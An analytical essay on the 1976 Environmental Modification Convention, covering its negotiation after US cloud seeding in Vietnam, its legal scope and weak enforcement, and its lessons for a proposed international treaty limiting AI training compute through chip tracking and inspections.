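# The 1976 Environmental Modification Convention as a precedent for banning AI in advance

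## How the ban on weather warfare was negotiated

The Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) is a treaty in which states promise not to use the weather, the seas, the ground or other natural systems as weapons against one another. Its formal name is the "Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use of Environmental Modification ..." Most of those techniques did not exist when the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 December 1976. People who want an international ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human cognitive performance, can cite ENMOD as evidence that rival powers can outlaw a dangerous technology before it matures.

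A preemptive ban is a legal prohibition that states agree to before a technology is mature or in general use. It can be a use ban, which forbids employing the technology in a given way, or a development ban, which also forbids researching or building it. ENMOD is a use ban, while the proposals for superintelligence are development bans. The US Senate in 1973 and the Soviet government in 1974 each proposed a weather treaty that would also have restricted development, but negotiators adopted neither proposal.

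### Cloud seeding and Operation Popeye

Cloud seeding prompted the treaty. Many clouds hold water droplets that stay liquid below the freezing point. An aircraft drops silver iodide or lead iodide into a rising column of air inside such a cloud, and the droplets freeze around the particles. Freezing releases heat, so the air rises faster and draws in more moist air from below. The cloud swells for a few minutes, stops growing and collapses as a shower. Lieutenant Colonel Ed Soyster, of the Joint Chiefs of Staff organization, explained this to a Senate subcommittee at a top secret hearing on 20 March 1974. The transcript appears in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Weather Modification* (1974).

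Seeding works only on clouds that are already close to raining, and too much iodide, or iodide in the wrong place, tends to break them up. Soyster said the effect normally lasted about half an hour, and six hours at most, over an area perhaps 20 miles across. The effect is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe the rain that would have fallen without seeding. In an early 1974 study, the Department of Defense concluded that the state of the art was "minimal" even for fog and rain, where knowledge was most advanced.

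The US military had by then used cloud seeding in combat for more than five years. In 1966 the Pentagon's research office proposed seeding as a way to hamper North Vietnamese supply lines. That October, crews carried out 56 trial seedings over the Laotian panhandle and reported that more than 85 percent of the clouds reacted well. Operations began on 20 March 1967 and continued every rainy season until 5 July 1972, under several code names, the best known being Popeye. The aim was to make the monsoon start earlier and end later, so that rain would soften dirt roads, cause landslides and wash out river crossings along the Ho Chi Minh trail. Aircraft based in Thailand flew 2,602 sorties and released 47,409 seeding cartridges, mainly over Laos but also over smaller areas of Vietnam and Cambodia. The program cost about $3.6 million a year.

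Nobody knows how much extra rain fell. There were too few ground stations to measure it, so the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated it from the number of cartridges and the physical properties of the air mass, and arrived at increases of up to 30 percent in limited areas. That method assumes much of what it is supposed to establish. Soyster's figures for June 1971 have a similar weakness, because the crews themselves judged that 1,275 of the 1,391 cartridges they released were successful. The Pentagon counted 329 route segments as influenced by the rain, but reconnaissance confirmed significant water damage on only 46. Sensors in eastern Laos recorded a fall in supply traffic from over 9,000 movements a week in early April to under 900 by the end of June. But the monsoon arrives in those months every year, and one of the two steepest weekly drops that June came during a typhoon.

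Soyster himself called the results "limited and unverifiable." Dennis Doolin, the Pentagon official who led the briefing, said seeding might have raised rainfall from 21 inches to 23, and he doubted that he would have noticed the difference on the ground.

The secrecy was remarkable for such a weak weapon. The larger aircraft flew under cover of ordinary weather reconnaissance. About 1,400 people received clearance over the years, but Doolin, whose job covered Southeast Asia, was not among them and first learned of the program from a newspaper column. The Pentagon did not tell the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. As far as Doolin knew, nobody told the Thai government either. An interagency committee studying weather modification policy asked for information and did not get it.

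Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 18 April 1972 that "we have never engaged in that type of activity over North Vietnam." Crews had seeded clouds over North Vietnam in 1967 and 1968. In January 1974 Laird wrote to the committee's chairman to correct the record, saying that he had only just found out. That may well be true, because the flights over the North stopped in November 1968, before he took office. But that does not make his answer candid, because seeding over Laos continued under him until July 1972 and, as Science for the People's *Weather Modification and War* pointed out, an aircraft can affect rainfall in a country as small as North Vietnam without flying over it.

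### From exposure to a treaty

The rainmaking program became public in stages. The Pentagon Papers, the classified history of the Vietnam War that reached the press in 1971, contained a reference to rainmaking over Laos. On 3 July 1972, the *New York Times* published a report by Seymour Hersh under the headline "Rainmaking is Used as a Weapon by U.S." The last seeding mission flew two days later. *Negotiating a treaty on environmental modification warfare* (Juda, 1978) cites Hersh's report among the disclosures that led to the treaty.

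That same month the US government renounced the hostile use of climate modification, even if such techniques should one day prove feasible, according to the Federation of American Scientists' chronology of the treaty. Officials used the term for long-term changes over an area of indeterminate size, such as melting the Greenland ice cap, which nobody could bring about at the time. The administration put off a decision on the military use of weather modification, which included cloud seeding because its effects are short-term and local.

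Senator Claiborne Pell of Rhode Island wanted much more. In 1972 he and 13 other senators introduced Senate Resolution 281, calling for a treaty against environmental warfare, and in 1973 he reintroduced it as Senate Resolution 71. The Senate passed it on 11 July 1973 by 82 votes to 10. The resolution was not binding, but it came with a draft treaty that would have banned development, requiring the complete cessation of "research, experimentation, and use" of weather, climate, earthquake and ocean modification as weapons.

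Not every witness at Pell's hearings agreed. Howard Taubenfeld, a law professor, found it hard to see why an army should be allowed to blow up enemy soldiers on the battlefield but not to muddy the roads they took to get there. He also doubted that anyone could separate military from civilian research, because both used the same cloud studies and seeding equipment. In the Soviet Union, he noted, the military fired the shells in civilian hail suppression programs. The administration asked to postpone the whole matter until it knew more.

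On 25 January 1974, the day of Pell's first hearing that year, Henry Kissinger, then both secretary of state and national security adviser, ordered the Pentagon study. A wider interagency report followed in May. *Paper Prepared by Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* summarized the report's three options. The Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred Option 1, which was to accept no restraints. Option 2 was to ban only techniques with long-term, widespread or especially severe effects, which would still allow local rainmaking and fog control. The Pentagon's civilian leaders backed it, and the Joint Chiefs could accept it. Option 3, which the State Department and the arms control agency supported, would have banned all hostile uses, including rainmaking like Operation Popeye. None of the options restricted research, and Pell's proposed ban on development had already been dropped.

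At the Moscow summit, on 3 July 1974, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to hold talks on the dangers of environmental warfare. Before those talks began, Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko wrote to the UN secretary-general on 7 August, two days before Nixon resigned, and on 24 September the Soviet delegation put a draft convention before the General Assembly, as the State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976* records. Its first article would have bound states "not to develop" means of influencing the environment for military purposes. The draft also listed acts that were already possible, such as burning vegetation and drying up rivers.

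The US government wanted something narrower, and it wanted to settle the matter with the Soviets first. The National Security Council's *Minutes of a Senior Review Group Meeting* record Kissinger telling colleagues on 28 August 1974 that the bilateral talks were "a device to block discussion of this issue at the UN." He then recommended Option 2 to the new president, Gerald Ford. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, he warned Ford that critics might accuse the United States of banning everything "except the things we know how to do and have done," but he thought the problem manageable. Ford agreed to Option 2, and on 15 October Kissinger instructed the agencies in *National Security Decision Memorandum 277* (1974) to approach the Soviets on that basis.

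The National Security Council's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Group* set out the American plan for the talks. American diplomats were to keep the discussion on use and away from research. If the Soviets raised research, the Americans would reply that the same work served civil and military ends and that nobody could verify a ban on the military part. If the Soviets raised rainmaking, the Americans would reply that its effects were transient and that a single aircraft could do it unnoticed. The diplomats were also to find out what they could about Soviet capabilities, though the arms control agency doubted they would learn much.

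The United States and the Soviet Union met three times in 1974 and 1975, starting in Moscow. In the spring of 1975 Kissinger approved an American draft for submission in Geneva, and in August the two delegations presented identical texts to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the multilateral body that negotiated such treaties. The texts omitted the Soviet clause against development and the list of burned forests and drained rivers. The operative phrase, "widespread, long-lasting or severe," was nearly the same as the one the Pentagon had proposed a year earlier.

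In 1976 the Geneva committee set up a working group, where other governments helped modify the text over the spring and summer. The new version provided for periodic review conferences and a committee of experts to investigate suspected violations. The negotiators also agreed on a set of Understandings, which explain four of the articles. The Understandings are part of the negotiating record but not of the treaty. Several states still disliked the threshold that effects had to reach for the ban to apply, and many resented having to work from a text that the superpowers had settled between themselves. Juda reads the episode as a sign that the divide between North and South had spread to arms control. Even the resolution approving the convention included a statement that such drafts should result from effective negotiation and take account of the interests of all states.

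The General Assembly adopted that resolution on 10 December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions. The convention opened for signature in Geneva on 18 May 1977, and the United States and 33 other countries signed it that day. It entered into force on 5 October 1978, after the twentieth ratification. The US Senate consented to ratification on 28 November 1979 by 98 votes to 0, and the treaty took effect for the United States on 17 January 1980.

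### Why they agreed

Embarrassment over Vietnam put weather warfare on the agenda but did not decide the terms. Without Operation Popeye, the American rainmaking campaign during the Vietnam War, there would probably have been no Pell resolution, which Carter (1978) credited in *Convention on the Hostile Use of Environmental Modification Techniques* when he sent the treaty to the Senate. A government acting mainly out of shame over rainmaking would have chosen Option 3 and renounced it. Ford chose the option that kept it, although both Guhin and Kissinger expected that the United States might have to give way on this later and did not much mind.

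Détente, the easing of relations between Washington and Moscow in the early 1970s, explains the timing and form of the ban. Soviet motives are less clear, because the American papers contain only guesses about them. At the August 1974 meeting, William Clements, the deputy secretary of defense, complained that he did not understand why Moscow wanted an agreement. Kissinger suggested that the Soviets may have wanted something to sign at the summit, that they may have been behind in the technology and worried about American work, or that they may have found something promising and wanted to keep the Americans out of it. He leaned toward the first two explanations but called this a gut feeling. Juda quotes a less charitable view from Alva Myrdal, a Swedish diplomat with twelve years in disarmament talks, who thought the superpowers were in "a kind of conspiracy" to trade minor concessions and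 carry on with the arms race.

Some in Congress feared future techniques. Pell said repeatedly that he worried about what might come after rainmaking, such as steered hurricanes and artificial earthquakes, and not about rainmaking itself. In the executive branch, uncertainty about future techniques often made officials reluctant to accept limits. The Joint Chiefs opposed Option 3 because a technological breakthrough might one day make the banned methods worth having, and the Pentagon insisted on continuing research so that nobody could surprise it. Guhin listed ruling out "the most dangerous and destructive possibilities" as an advantage of Option 2, but added that most of them would have limited military use, if any.

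That last point has the best support in the documents. Guhin called rainmaking a "weapon of opportunity" because it worked only when suitable clouds were over the target at the right time. Changing another country's climate might ruin the user's own, and nobody could control the effects of an earthquake or a tsunami. Even the Joint Chiefs, who wanted no treaty, conceded that Option 2 would do no serious damage to the country's military posture, a clear sign that the government was giving up very little.

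Ionospheric techniques fit this explanation badly. According to the Pentagon study, disturbing the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere, could have significant military uses, including disrupting radio communications and the detection of missile launches. Guhin's paper set these techniques aside for further study, outside all three options, but the finished treaty covers them. This is about the closest thing to a sacrifice in the American record, though the military value depended on a controllable technique that did not yet exist.

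The ban was only partly preemptive. Rainmaking had been used in combat for more than five years before the General Assembly voted, and the treaty covers it when the effects are large enough. Hurricane steering was still a theory. Robert Ingersoll, the deputy secretary of state, told the August 1974 meeting that the United States could create earthquakes. Kissinger replied, "Not really," and an official from the arms control agency said it would work only if the enemy moved onto the fault first.

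## What the convention prohibits and what it permits

The first three of ENMOD's ten articles set out what it prohibits and permits. In Article I of the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* (1976), each party promises not to engage in "military or any other hostile use" of environmental modification techniques that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" and serve "as the means of destruction, damage or injury to any other State Party." Each party also promises not to help or encourage anyone else to do so. Article II defines these techniques as those that change the "dynamics, composition or structure" of outer space or the Earth, including its plants and animals, crust, waters and atmosphere, through "the deliberate manipulation of natural processes." Under Article III, the convention does not restrict peaceful uses of these techniques.

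A state therefore breaks Article I only if all of these conditions hold:

- It deliberately manipulates a natural process.
- Its purpose is military or otherwise hostile.
- The manipulation is the means of harming another party to the treaty.
- The effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe.

The word "deliberate" excludes incidental damage by armies, such as a forest fire started by a stray shell. But Vöneky (2020) argues in *Limiting the Misuse of the Environment during Peacetime and War* that only the manipulation has to be deliberate, so a state that meant to cause a small flood and caused a vast one would still be in breach.

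According to the United Nations record of the 1976 negotiations, the British, Swedish, Canadian and Egyptian delegations found the phrase "military or any other hostile use" confusing and doubted that it needed the word "military," since an army can use environmental modification techniques without hostility. The United States and the Soviet Union kept the word for emphasis. They explained that the ban applied only to techniques used to do harm, so an army could still use environmental modification on maneuvers or to help the civilian economy. The ban also covered self-defense. When the British asked about repelling an invader on a state's own soil, both superpowers replied that the ban applied regardless of borders.

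The American delegation read "destruction, damage or injury" broadly, to include harm to a party's troops, civilians, cities, industries, farms, transport and natural resources. But the convention protects only states that have joined it. The Netherlands, Iran, Japan, Egypt, Yugoslavia and Mexico wanted the ban to protect every state. The Soviet delegation answered that non-parties would then be protected while remaining free to attack the parties, and would have no reason to join. The treaty has 78 parties, including every permanent member of the Security Council except France (Murphy and Obregón Gieseken, *ENMOD*). Britain and the Netherlands have declared that they will extend the same restraint to non-parties that observe it themselves. Vöneky reads the convention as excluding damage that falls only on the high seas or outer space.

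### The threshold

The Understandings define the three adjectives that Article I leaves undefined. "Widespread" means covering an area on the scale of several hundred square kilometers. "Long-lasting" means lasting for a period of months, or approximately a season. "Severe" means involving serious or significant disruption or harm to people, natural or economic resources, or other assets. An effect has to meet only one of these definitions, so a flood that covered 500 square kilometers would cross the threshold even if it drained away within a week.

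The American delegation first proposed that "severe" mean "very serious damage or injury to persons or property," but negotiators settled on a lower threshold and added economic resources. The terms are still loosely defined. Turkey, which signed the treaty but never ratified it, stated on signing that the terms needed clear definitions and that it would otherwise interpret them itself.

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war, forbids methods of warfare that are intended or expected to cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the natural environment. ENMOD's similar phrase uses "or" instead of "and", so the protocol requires all three conditions while ENMOD requires only one. The protocol's negotiators also understood "long-term" to mean a decade or more, whereas ENMOD's threshold is about a season. The week-long flood would fall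 well short of the protocol's standard. But the protocol is broader in that it covers damage from any weapon. *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use*, a May 2026 fact sheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), calls the two treaties complementary because ENMOD stops states from using the environment as a weapon, while the protocol protects the environment from weapons in general.

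Mexico objected to having a threshold at all. Its delegation rewrote Article I as a permission, under which each party "shall be entitled to use" these techniques to damage another party as long as the effects stayed below the threshold, and called the two versions legally equivalent. Argentina also warned that the clause could legitimize any use below the threshold. Pakistan, Iran, Yugoslavia and, on balance, the Netherlands preferred a ban without a threshold.

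The Americans replied that without the clause, states would quarrel over trivial incidents and make accusations that nobody could prove. The Soviets said that large effects were the main danger. But Argentina expected no more trivial complaints without the clause than under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, whose scope did not depend on what anyone could verify.

Mexico overstated the legal point, because a treaty does not authorize an act by failing to prohibit it, and the other laws of war still apply. But Mexico was right about American intentions, because Ford had chosen a threshold of this kind knowing that it would leave local rainmaking legal. On 3 September 1976 the American delegation argued instead that the threshold was low enough to discourage any hostile use with effects anywhere near it. Mexico voted against the treaty in December. According to *Convention on the Prohibition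 of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, a page from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), delegations tried again at later review conferences to remove or clarify the clause but could not agree to remove it.

### Rainmaking as a test case

Suppose the United States repeated Operation Popeye today against Vietnam, which is now a party. Seeding clouds with silver iodide deliberately manipulates a natural process, and Vöneky has no doubt that the treaty covers it. Washing out an enemy's supply roads is a hostile purpose. It would matter little that most of the rain fell on Laos, because the American delegation said in 1976 that the ban applied regardless of borders and that harm to a party's troops and transport counted.

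Proving the harm would be harder. During the original campaign, reconnaissance confirmed significant water damage on 46 route segments, but nobody could tell how much of the rain would have fallen anyway.

The uncertain part is whether cloud seeding would meet the threshold. Soyster, the officer who briefed the Senate, estimated that a seeding affected an area perhaps 20 miles across, or about 800 square kilometers. The American delegation measured only the area that suffered damage, and most of the ground under a rainstorm only gets wet, so a seeding could fall short of "widespread" even though 800 square kilometers seems large enough. The delegation did allow damage to add up over a series of operations lasting months or years, provided that the whole area suffered it at about the same time. A campaign that closed every road in a province at once might therefore qualify, but one that damaged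 forty-six stretches of road probably would not.

The Understandings do not settle whether to measure duration by a single seeding or by the whole campaign. A single seeding lasted six hours at most, but the campaign returned every rainy season and aimed to make the monsoon longer. Severity depends on how much rain the seeding added. One Pentagon official guessed two inches on top of 21, which would hardly disrupt anything. An increase of 30 percent, the top of the Defense Intelligence Agency's range, might disrupt roads that were already close to washing out.

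American statements from 1976 conflict on whether the convention prohibits hostile rainmaking. In September the delegation said that any hostile use producing one of the phenomena listed in the Understandings, which include changes in precipitation, would violate Article I, because everyone would assume an intention to exceed the threshold. Earlier in the session, however, it had named rainmaking as a technique that might not be expected to cause effects above the threshold. A repeat of Operation Popeye would be a breach under the September statement, regardless of measured rainfall, but would probably be legal under the earlier one. The earlier statement fits better with what Ford had approved. If it is correct, the treaty prohibits hostile rainmaking only when it is effective enough to exceed the threshold.

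### What remains free

Article I prohibits use but not the steps that come before it. A party may research, develop, test and possess a technique that it could never lawfully use against another party. In 1976 the Dutch delegation proposed a ban on preparation for use, which it said would in effect stop research and development for hostile ends. Hungary, Argentina and Romania supported the proposal. The United States called such a ban unrealistic and ineffective and suggested exchanging information about research instead. Canada pointed out that the same techniques served peaceful and military purposes, and India said the idea had already proved impracticable in other arms agreements. Sweden, Japan, Egypt and Pakistan also wanted to outlaw threats to use such techniques. The superpowers thought a ban on use made this unnecessary, and the convention does not mention threats.

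A few readers nonetheless interpret the treaty as banning development. The East German delegation maintained that "military use" included military testing and the preparation of armed forces. Vöneky argues that a promise "not to engage" in hostile use rules out developing techniques for that purpose. The negotiating history makes this hard to accept, because delegations asked for a development ban and did not get one. The drafters also left out the word "development", although it appears in the title of the Biological Weapons Convention, which Vöneky herself describes as a kind of model for ENMOD. Even her reading would not restrict much, because it permits any research that has at least one plausible peaceful purpose, and research on clouds or climate nearly always has one.

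Article III permits peaceful environmental modification and commits the parties to sharing knowledge of the same techniques that they may not use as weapons. They undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of scientific and technological information on peaceful uses, and those in a position to do so must contribute to international cooperation.

### Old methods or only new ones

Lawyers disagree about whether ENMOD covers anything that an ordinary army can do. Many have read it as a treaty about science fiction, mainly because the Understandings list earthquakes, tsunamis, an upset in the ecological balance of a region, and changes in weather, climate, ocean currents, the ozone layer and the ionosphere. The West German delegation complained in 1976 that several of these were not feasible and asked for the list to include the diversion of rivers, which was feasible. The American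 delegation conceded that some of the techniques were only theoretically possible but said it was important to prevent their use before they were perfected. The Soviets added that techniques inconceivable at the time could develop rapidly. These American and Soviet statements are the clearest evidence in the negotiating record that the sponsors intended a preemptive ban.

Under the narrow view, a state breaks the treaty only when it uses a natural force to cause the damage. Vöneky reports that most scholars therefore exclude setting fire to oil wells, because this destroys human-made installations. She excludes ordinary air and water pollution for a similar reason.

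Joanna Jarose, a legal scholar at the University of Adelaide, argues for a much wider scope in the Lieber Institute's *ENMOD* (2025), which draws on her longer 2024 article. Article II does not require advanced technology. Its wording can cover a soldier who burns a forest, floods a valley or poisons a water source, if the purpose is to change the environment. The list in the Understandings is expressly incomplete and contains only examples that would always exceed the threshold, so it cannot set the limits of the definition. Jarose also found that delegates at the drafting conferences mentioned burning vegetation, diverting rivers and polluting the sea.

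The convention can cover low-technology methods such as spraying herbicides, which takes no new science and unleashes no force of nature. American forces had sprayed millions of liters of herbicides on the jungles of Vietnam. In 1976 the British delegation asked whether the draft would cover them, and the American delegation said yes, if a state used them to harm another party and the effects exceeded the threshold. The parties' 1992 review conference confirmed that hostile use of herbicides is prohibited if it "upsets the ecological balance of a region" and so has effects over the threshold. The conference could not agree on whether other low-technology methods were covered. Some governments apparently wanted herbicides to be the only one, and the Canadian delegate objected that it made no sense for a treaty about "exotic technologies yet to be invented" to also cover herbicides.

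Jarose's interpretation has since gained support. Murphy and Obregón Gieseken, legal advisers at the Red Cross committee, adopt it, including her examples of burning and poisoning. In 2025 Jarose had cited the committee's fact sheet as an example of the old view, because it described the ban in terms of hurricanes, tidal waves and changes in climate. The 2026 edition adds changes in weather patterns and upsets in ecological balance, but not fires or floods.

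The drafting history supports Jarose's reading of Article II less than the text does. When other delegations asked for more realistic examples, the superpowers did not restore the burned vegetation and drained rivers of the 1974 Soviet draft, which suggests that they had little wish to restrict methods they already had. But they did not write an exclusion for these methods into the treaty, and the American answer on herbicides is hard to reconcile with one. Jarose's reading is probably the better one, but governments have agreed on it only for herbicides. This matters for ENMOD's value as a precedent because, if she is right, the treaty is less of a preemptive ban than its admirers suppose, and the states that joined it gave up more than the American planners of 1974 had in mind.

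Article II could be this broad because it forbids nothing by itself. It covers cloud seeding for farmers. In Vöneky's view, it also covers gene drives, which spread an engineered trait through a wild population, and schemes to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. This doesn't worry governments that want to use these techniques, because the convention prohibits them only when one party uses them against another with effects above the threshold. That narrow ban made the wide definition easy to accept. The drafters of a development ban cannot make a wide definition acceptable in this way, because everything it covers becomes illegal to build.

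## How compliance is checked, and what an AI ban would have to check

A use ban is also easier to check than a development ban. Research is legal, so nobody has to inspect another country's laboratories, and the parties can wait until one of them believes another has attacked it. Article V of ENMOD sets out what that state can do.

### From consultation to the Security Council

The parties promise to consult one another about any problem with the treaty, either directly or through the United Nations. Any party may also ask the UN secretary-general to convene a Consultative Committee of Experts, and the secretary-general must do so within a month. Every party may appoint an expert. The secretary-general or a representative chairs the committee, and each expert may ask governments and international organizations for information and help.

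The committee can find facts, but it cannot rule on whether anyone broke the treaty. Under the convention's annex, the experts may vote on procedure but not on substance. They send the secretary-general a summary that must include "all views and information presented" to them, and every party receives a copy. Any party, including the accused state, can appoint an expert, so the accused state's denial would appear in the summary beside the accusation. Apart from the general promise to cooperate, nothing obliges a government to give the experts the information they request or let them onto its territory.

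Only the Security Council can go further. A party that has reason to suspect a breach may complain to the Council, with whatever evidence it has, and need not go through the committee first. If the Council investigates, the parties must cooperate. If it decides that a violation has harmed a party or is likely to, the others must help that party on request. But each of the Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions, and four of the five belong to ENMOD, so the states best equipped for environmental warfare can block action against themselves and their allies.

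ENMOD has few of the compliance checks found in stricter arms control treaties. The parties do not declare their weather research or equipment, and nobody inspects either. Under Article IV, each government takes whatever measures "it considers necessary" to prevent violations on its own territory. The treaty has a secretariat at the UN disarmament office in Geneva but no permanent inspectors. It required a review conference five years after entry into force but set no dates for later ones. A majority of the parties can request another conference. If ten years pass without one, the UN secretary-general must ask the parties whether they want one, and ten favorable replies are enough to convene it.

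### Telling altered rain from ordinary rain

Article V is of little use to a state that cannot tell whether anyone has attacked it. Like the Pentagon, a victim of hostile rainmaking could not tell how much rain would have fallen anyway. It would have to estimate this from past seasons, and rainfall varies from season to season.

Suppose a region gets 21 inches of rain in an average wet season, with a standard deviation of 4 inches. An enemy adds 2 inches, which was one Pentagon official's guess for Operation Popeye. In a single season, the added rain is half the standard deviation. Averaging over several seasons divides the standard error by the square root of the number of seasons, so the added rain would exceed two standard errors, a common test of significance, only after 16 seasons. This calculation assumes the climate stayed the same throughout.

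Even an obvious weather anomaly would not show who caused it. Leaks and newspaper reports, not rainfall measurements, exposed Operation Popeye. Intercepted orders or flight records would be better evidence than weather data, but small states seldom have the means to collect them.

Murphy and Obregón Gieseken are more hopeful. The UN Environment Programme and several private groups now regularly document environmental damage in wars, and in 2024 governments asked the UN program to develop guidance on collecting such data. This should make it easier to establish that damage was widespread, long-lasting or severe, but it helps less in showing who caused it or whether they meant to.

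### A record without complaints

No party has lodged a formal complaint under ENMOD, and the treaty has never led to litigation, according to Murphy and Obregón Gieseken. Governments have generally shown little interest in the treaty. Of the 48 states that signed, 16 never ratified. Only nine of its 78 parties, including China, joined in the past twenty years. United Nations records show that 35 parties attended the first review conference, in 1984. The second and last was in 1992. In 2013 the secretary-general asked whether the parties wanted a third, and fewer than ten said yes.

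During the Gulf War of 1991, Iraqi forces released millions of barrels of oil into the sea and set fire to more than 600 oil wells as they retreated from Kuwait. This might have led to a complaint under ENMOD, but Iraq was not a party to the treaty and so could not breach it. At the 1992 review conference, Argentina called the destruction a clear-cut example of what the treaty prohibited, although most scholars exclude oil fires from its scope.

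Claims for the damage went to a UN compensation commission instead. It was clear who had lit the fires. Even so, the commission and Iraq both demanded precise estimates and clear scientific evidence, and 94 percent of claims failed, according to *What can we learn from the UN post-war compensation system*, published by CEOBS, a British group that monitors the environmental effects of war.

The Kakhovka dam in southern Ukraine is a better test, because Russia and Ukraine are both parties to ENMOD. The dam was under Russian occupation when it gave way on 6 June 2023 and flooded dozens of settlements. The UN Security Council met that afternoon at the request of both governments, and each blamed the other. No speaker mentions ENMOD in the record of that session, the Council's *9340th meeting* (2023). The Russian and Latvian delegates, who otherwise disagreed, both cited Article 56 of Additional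 Protocol I, which specifically protects dams. Mozambique's delegate quoted the same protocol's rule on damage to the natural environment.

Martin Griffiths, the UN's humanitarian chief, told the meeting that the organization had no independent information about how the dam was destroyed. Ghana's delegate wanted independent verification, and Brazil's delegate called an investigation essential. Under ENMOD, either Russia or Ukraine could have asked for a committee of experts to establish the facts, but the experts would have needed Russian permission to visit the dam.

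Ukrinform's *Nova Kakhovka dam blast* reports that Ukraine's leaders instead decided to convene the Security Council and to appeal to the International Criminal Court and environmental organizations, citing the Geneva Convention. By July 2026, seven families whose relatives died in the disaster had a complaint before the UN Human Rights Committee, according to SITU's *Side event to the 62nd Session of the UN Human Rights Council* (2026).

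Ukraine probably passed over ENMOD because Additional Protocol I names dams, while ENMOD would have required Ukraine to show that Russia had deliberately manipulated a natural process. Ukraine would also have had to establish that ENMOD covers low-technology methods, which has long been disputed. A complaint would then have gone to the Security Council, which was already discussing the dam and where Russia has a veto. Proving responsibility was a problem under any treaty. Governments disputed who had caused the flood even though people around the world had watched it on their screens. ELIAMEP, a Greek foreign policy institute, judged that the available evidence pointed to Russia but did not allow a conclusive attribution.

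The lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that ENMOD works. Every party may have complied, but governments may also have lost interest or been unable to detect breaches. Compliance probably explains much of the lack of complaints, but mostly because nobody is known to be able to use a hurricane or an earthquake as a weapon, and the treaty deserves little credit for that. The 2013 replies are direct evidence of indifference, and Kakhovka shows that even a state with a serious grievance may not think to raise it under ENMOD. Undetected breaches are harder to assess, though the treaty's threshold limits the problem somewhat, because rainmaking too slight to notice would probably be legal anyway.

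Weak oversight is common in arms control. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body checks what states do, and at the second, states report on themselves. At the third, which is roughly where ENMOD belongs, parties can raise concerns but have no binding mechanism. Nearly 40 percent are at the lowest level, with no oversight. The analysis came out of a two-day research event at Uppsala University, so the sorting may be rough.

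Independent verification, the highest level, has become rare. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with it in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. A ban on building superintelligence would need independent verification, and more of it than most of those treaties had.

### Checking before the harm

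The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has drafted such a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* condenses the treaty's fifteen articles.

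The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI so far beyond human cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity." Inspectors could not use this definition directly, because nobody can reliably predict before training what an AI system will be able to do, and waiting until after training to find out may be too late.

The main difference from ENMOD is that an AI ban would have to catch violations before they did any harm. The victim of an environmental attack can usually complain afterward, and there is evidence to examine, even if it is ambiguous. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must stop dangerous AI before anyone has trained it. Once such a system existed, governments would have to control everything people did with it, and a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. Inspectors would therefore have to look for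 activities that are harmless in themselves, such as running many chips for several months.

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that a computer performs while it adjusts a model. It sets these limits:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must first submit their code, data and plans, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run.
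- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal, apart from authorized exceptions such as medical technology.
- For models that predate the agreement, further training above 10²³ FLOP is illegal.

The draft also treats any unauthorized training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an inspector would not have to prove a developer's intentions, whereas an ENMOD complainant must show a hostile purpose. But the ban would also cover a lot of harmless work. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low on purpose because nobody knows where the danger begins, and they describe their numbers as guesses.

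### Finding the chips

The draft would require inspectors to track hardware, because they cannot count arithmetic steps from outside a building. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their maximum speed, they would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a developer who stayed under the cluster limit could break the training limit only slowly.

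Governments would have 120 days to find and register every larger cluster, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data center. This tracking is feasible because the industry is concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to make them. China's own supply chain is a partial exception.

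At the declared sites, inspectors would check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. One method is to connect the chips with slow cables, since training needs much faster links than running a model does. Remote monitoring would be less intrusive, but owners could probably get around it today. Scher and colleagues think secure versions are two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would have to be in the building, or the chips would have to be turned off.

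Small clusters are the weakest point in this scheme. According to Scher and colleagues, data centers with 100,000 H100s are easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. On their assumptions about chip speed, 1,000 hidden H100s would reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days and could do thirty times as much in a year. One run just over the limit would probably not be dangerous, because the limit is so low, but a government that could hide 1,000 chips could go well past it. The draft relies on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections to catch such a government.

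### Checking research

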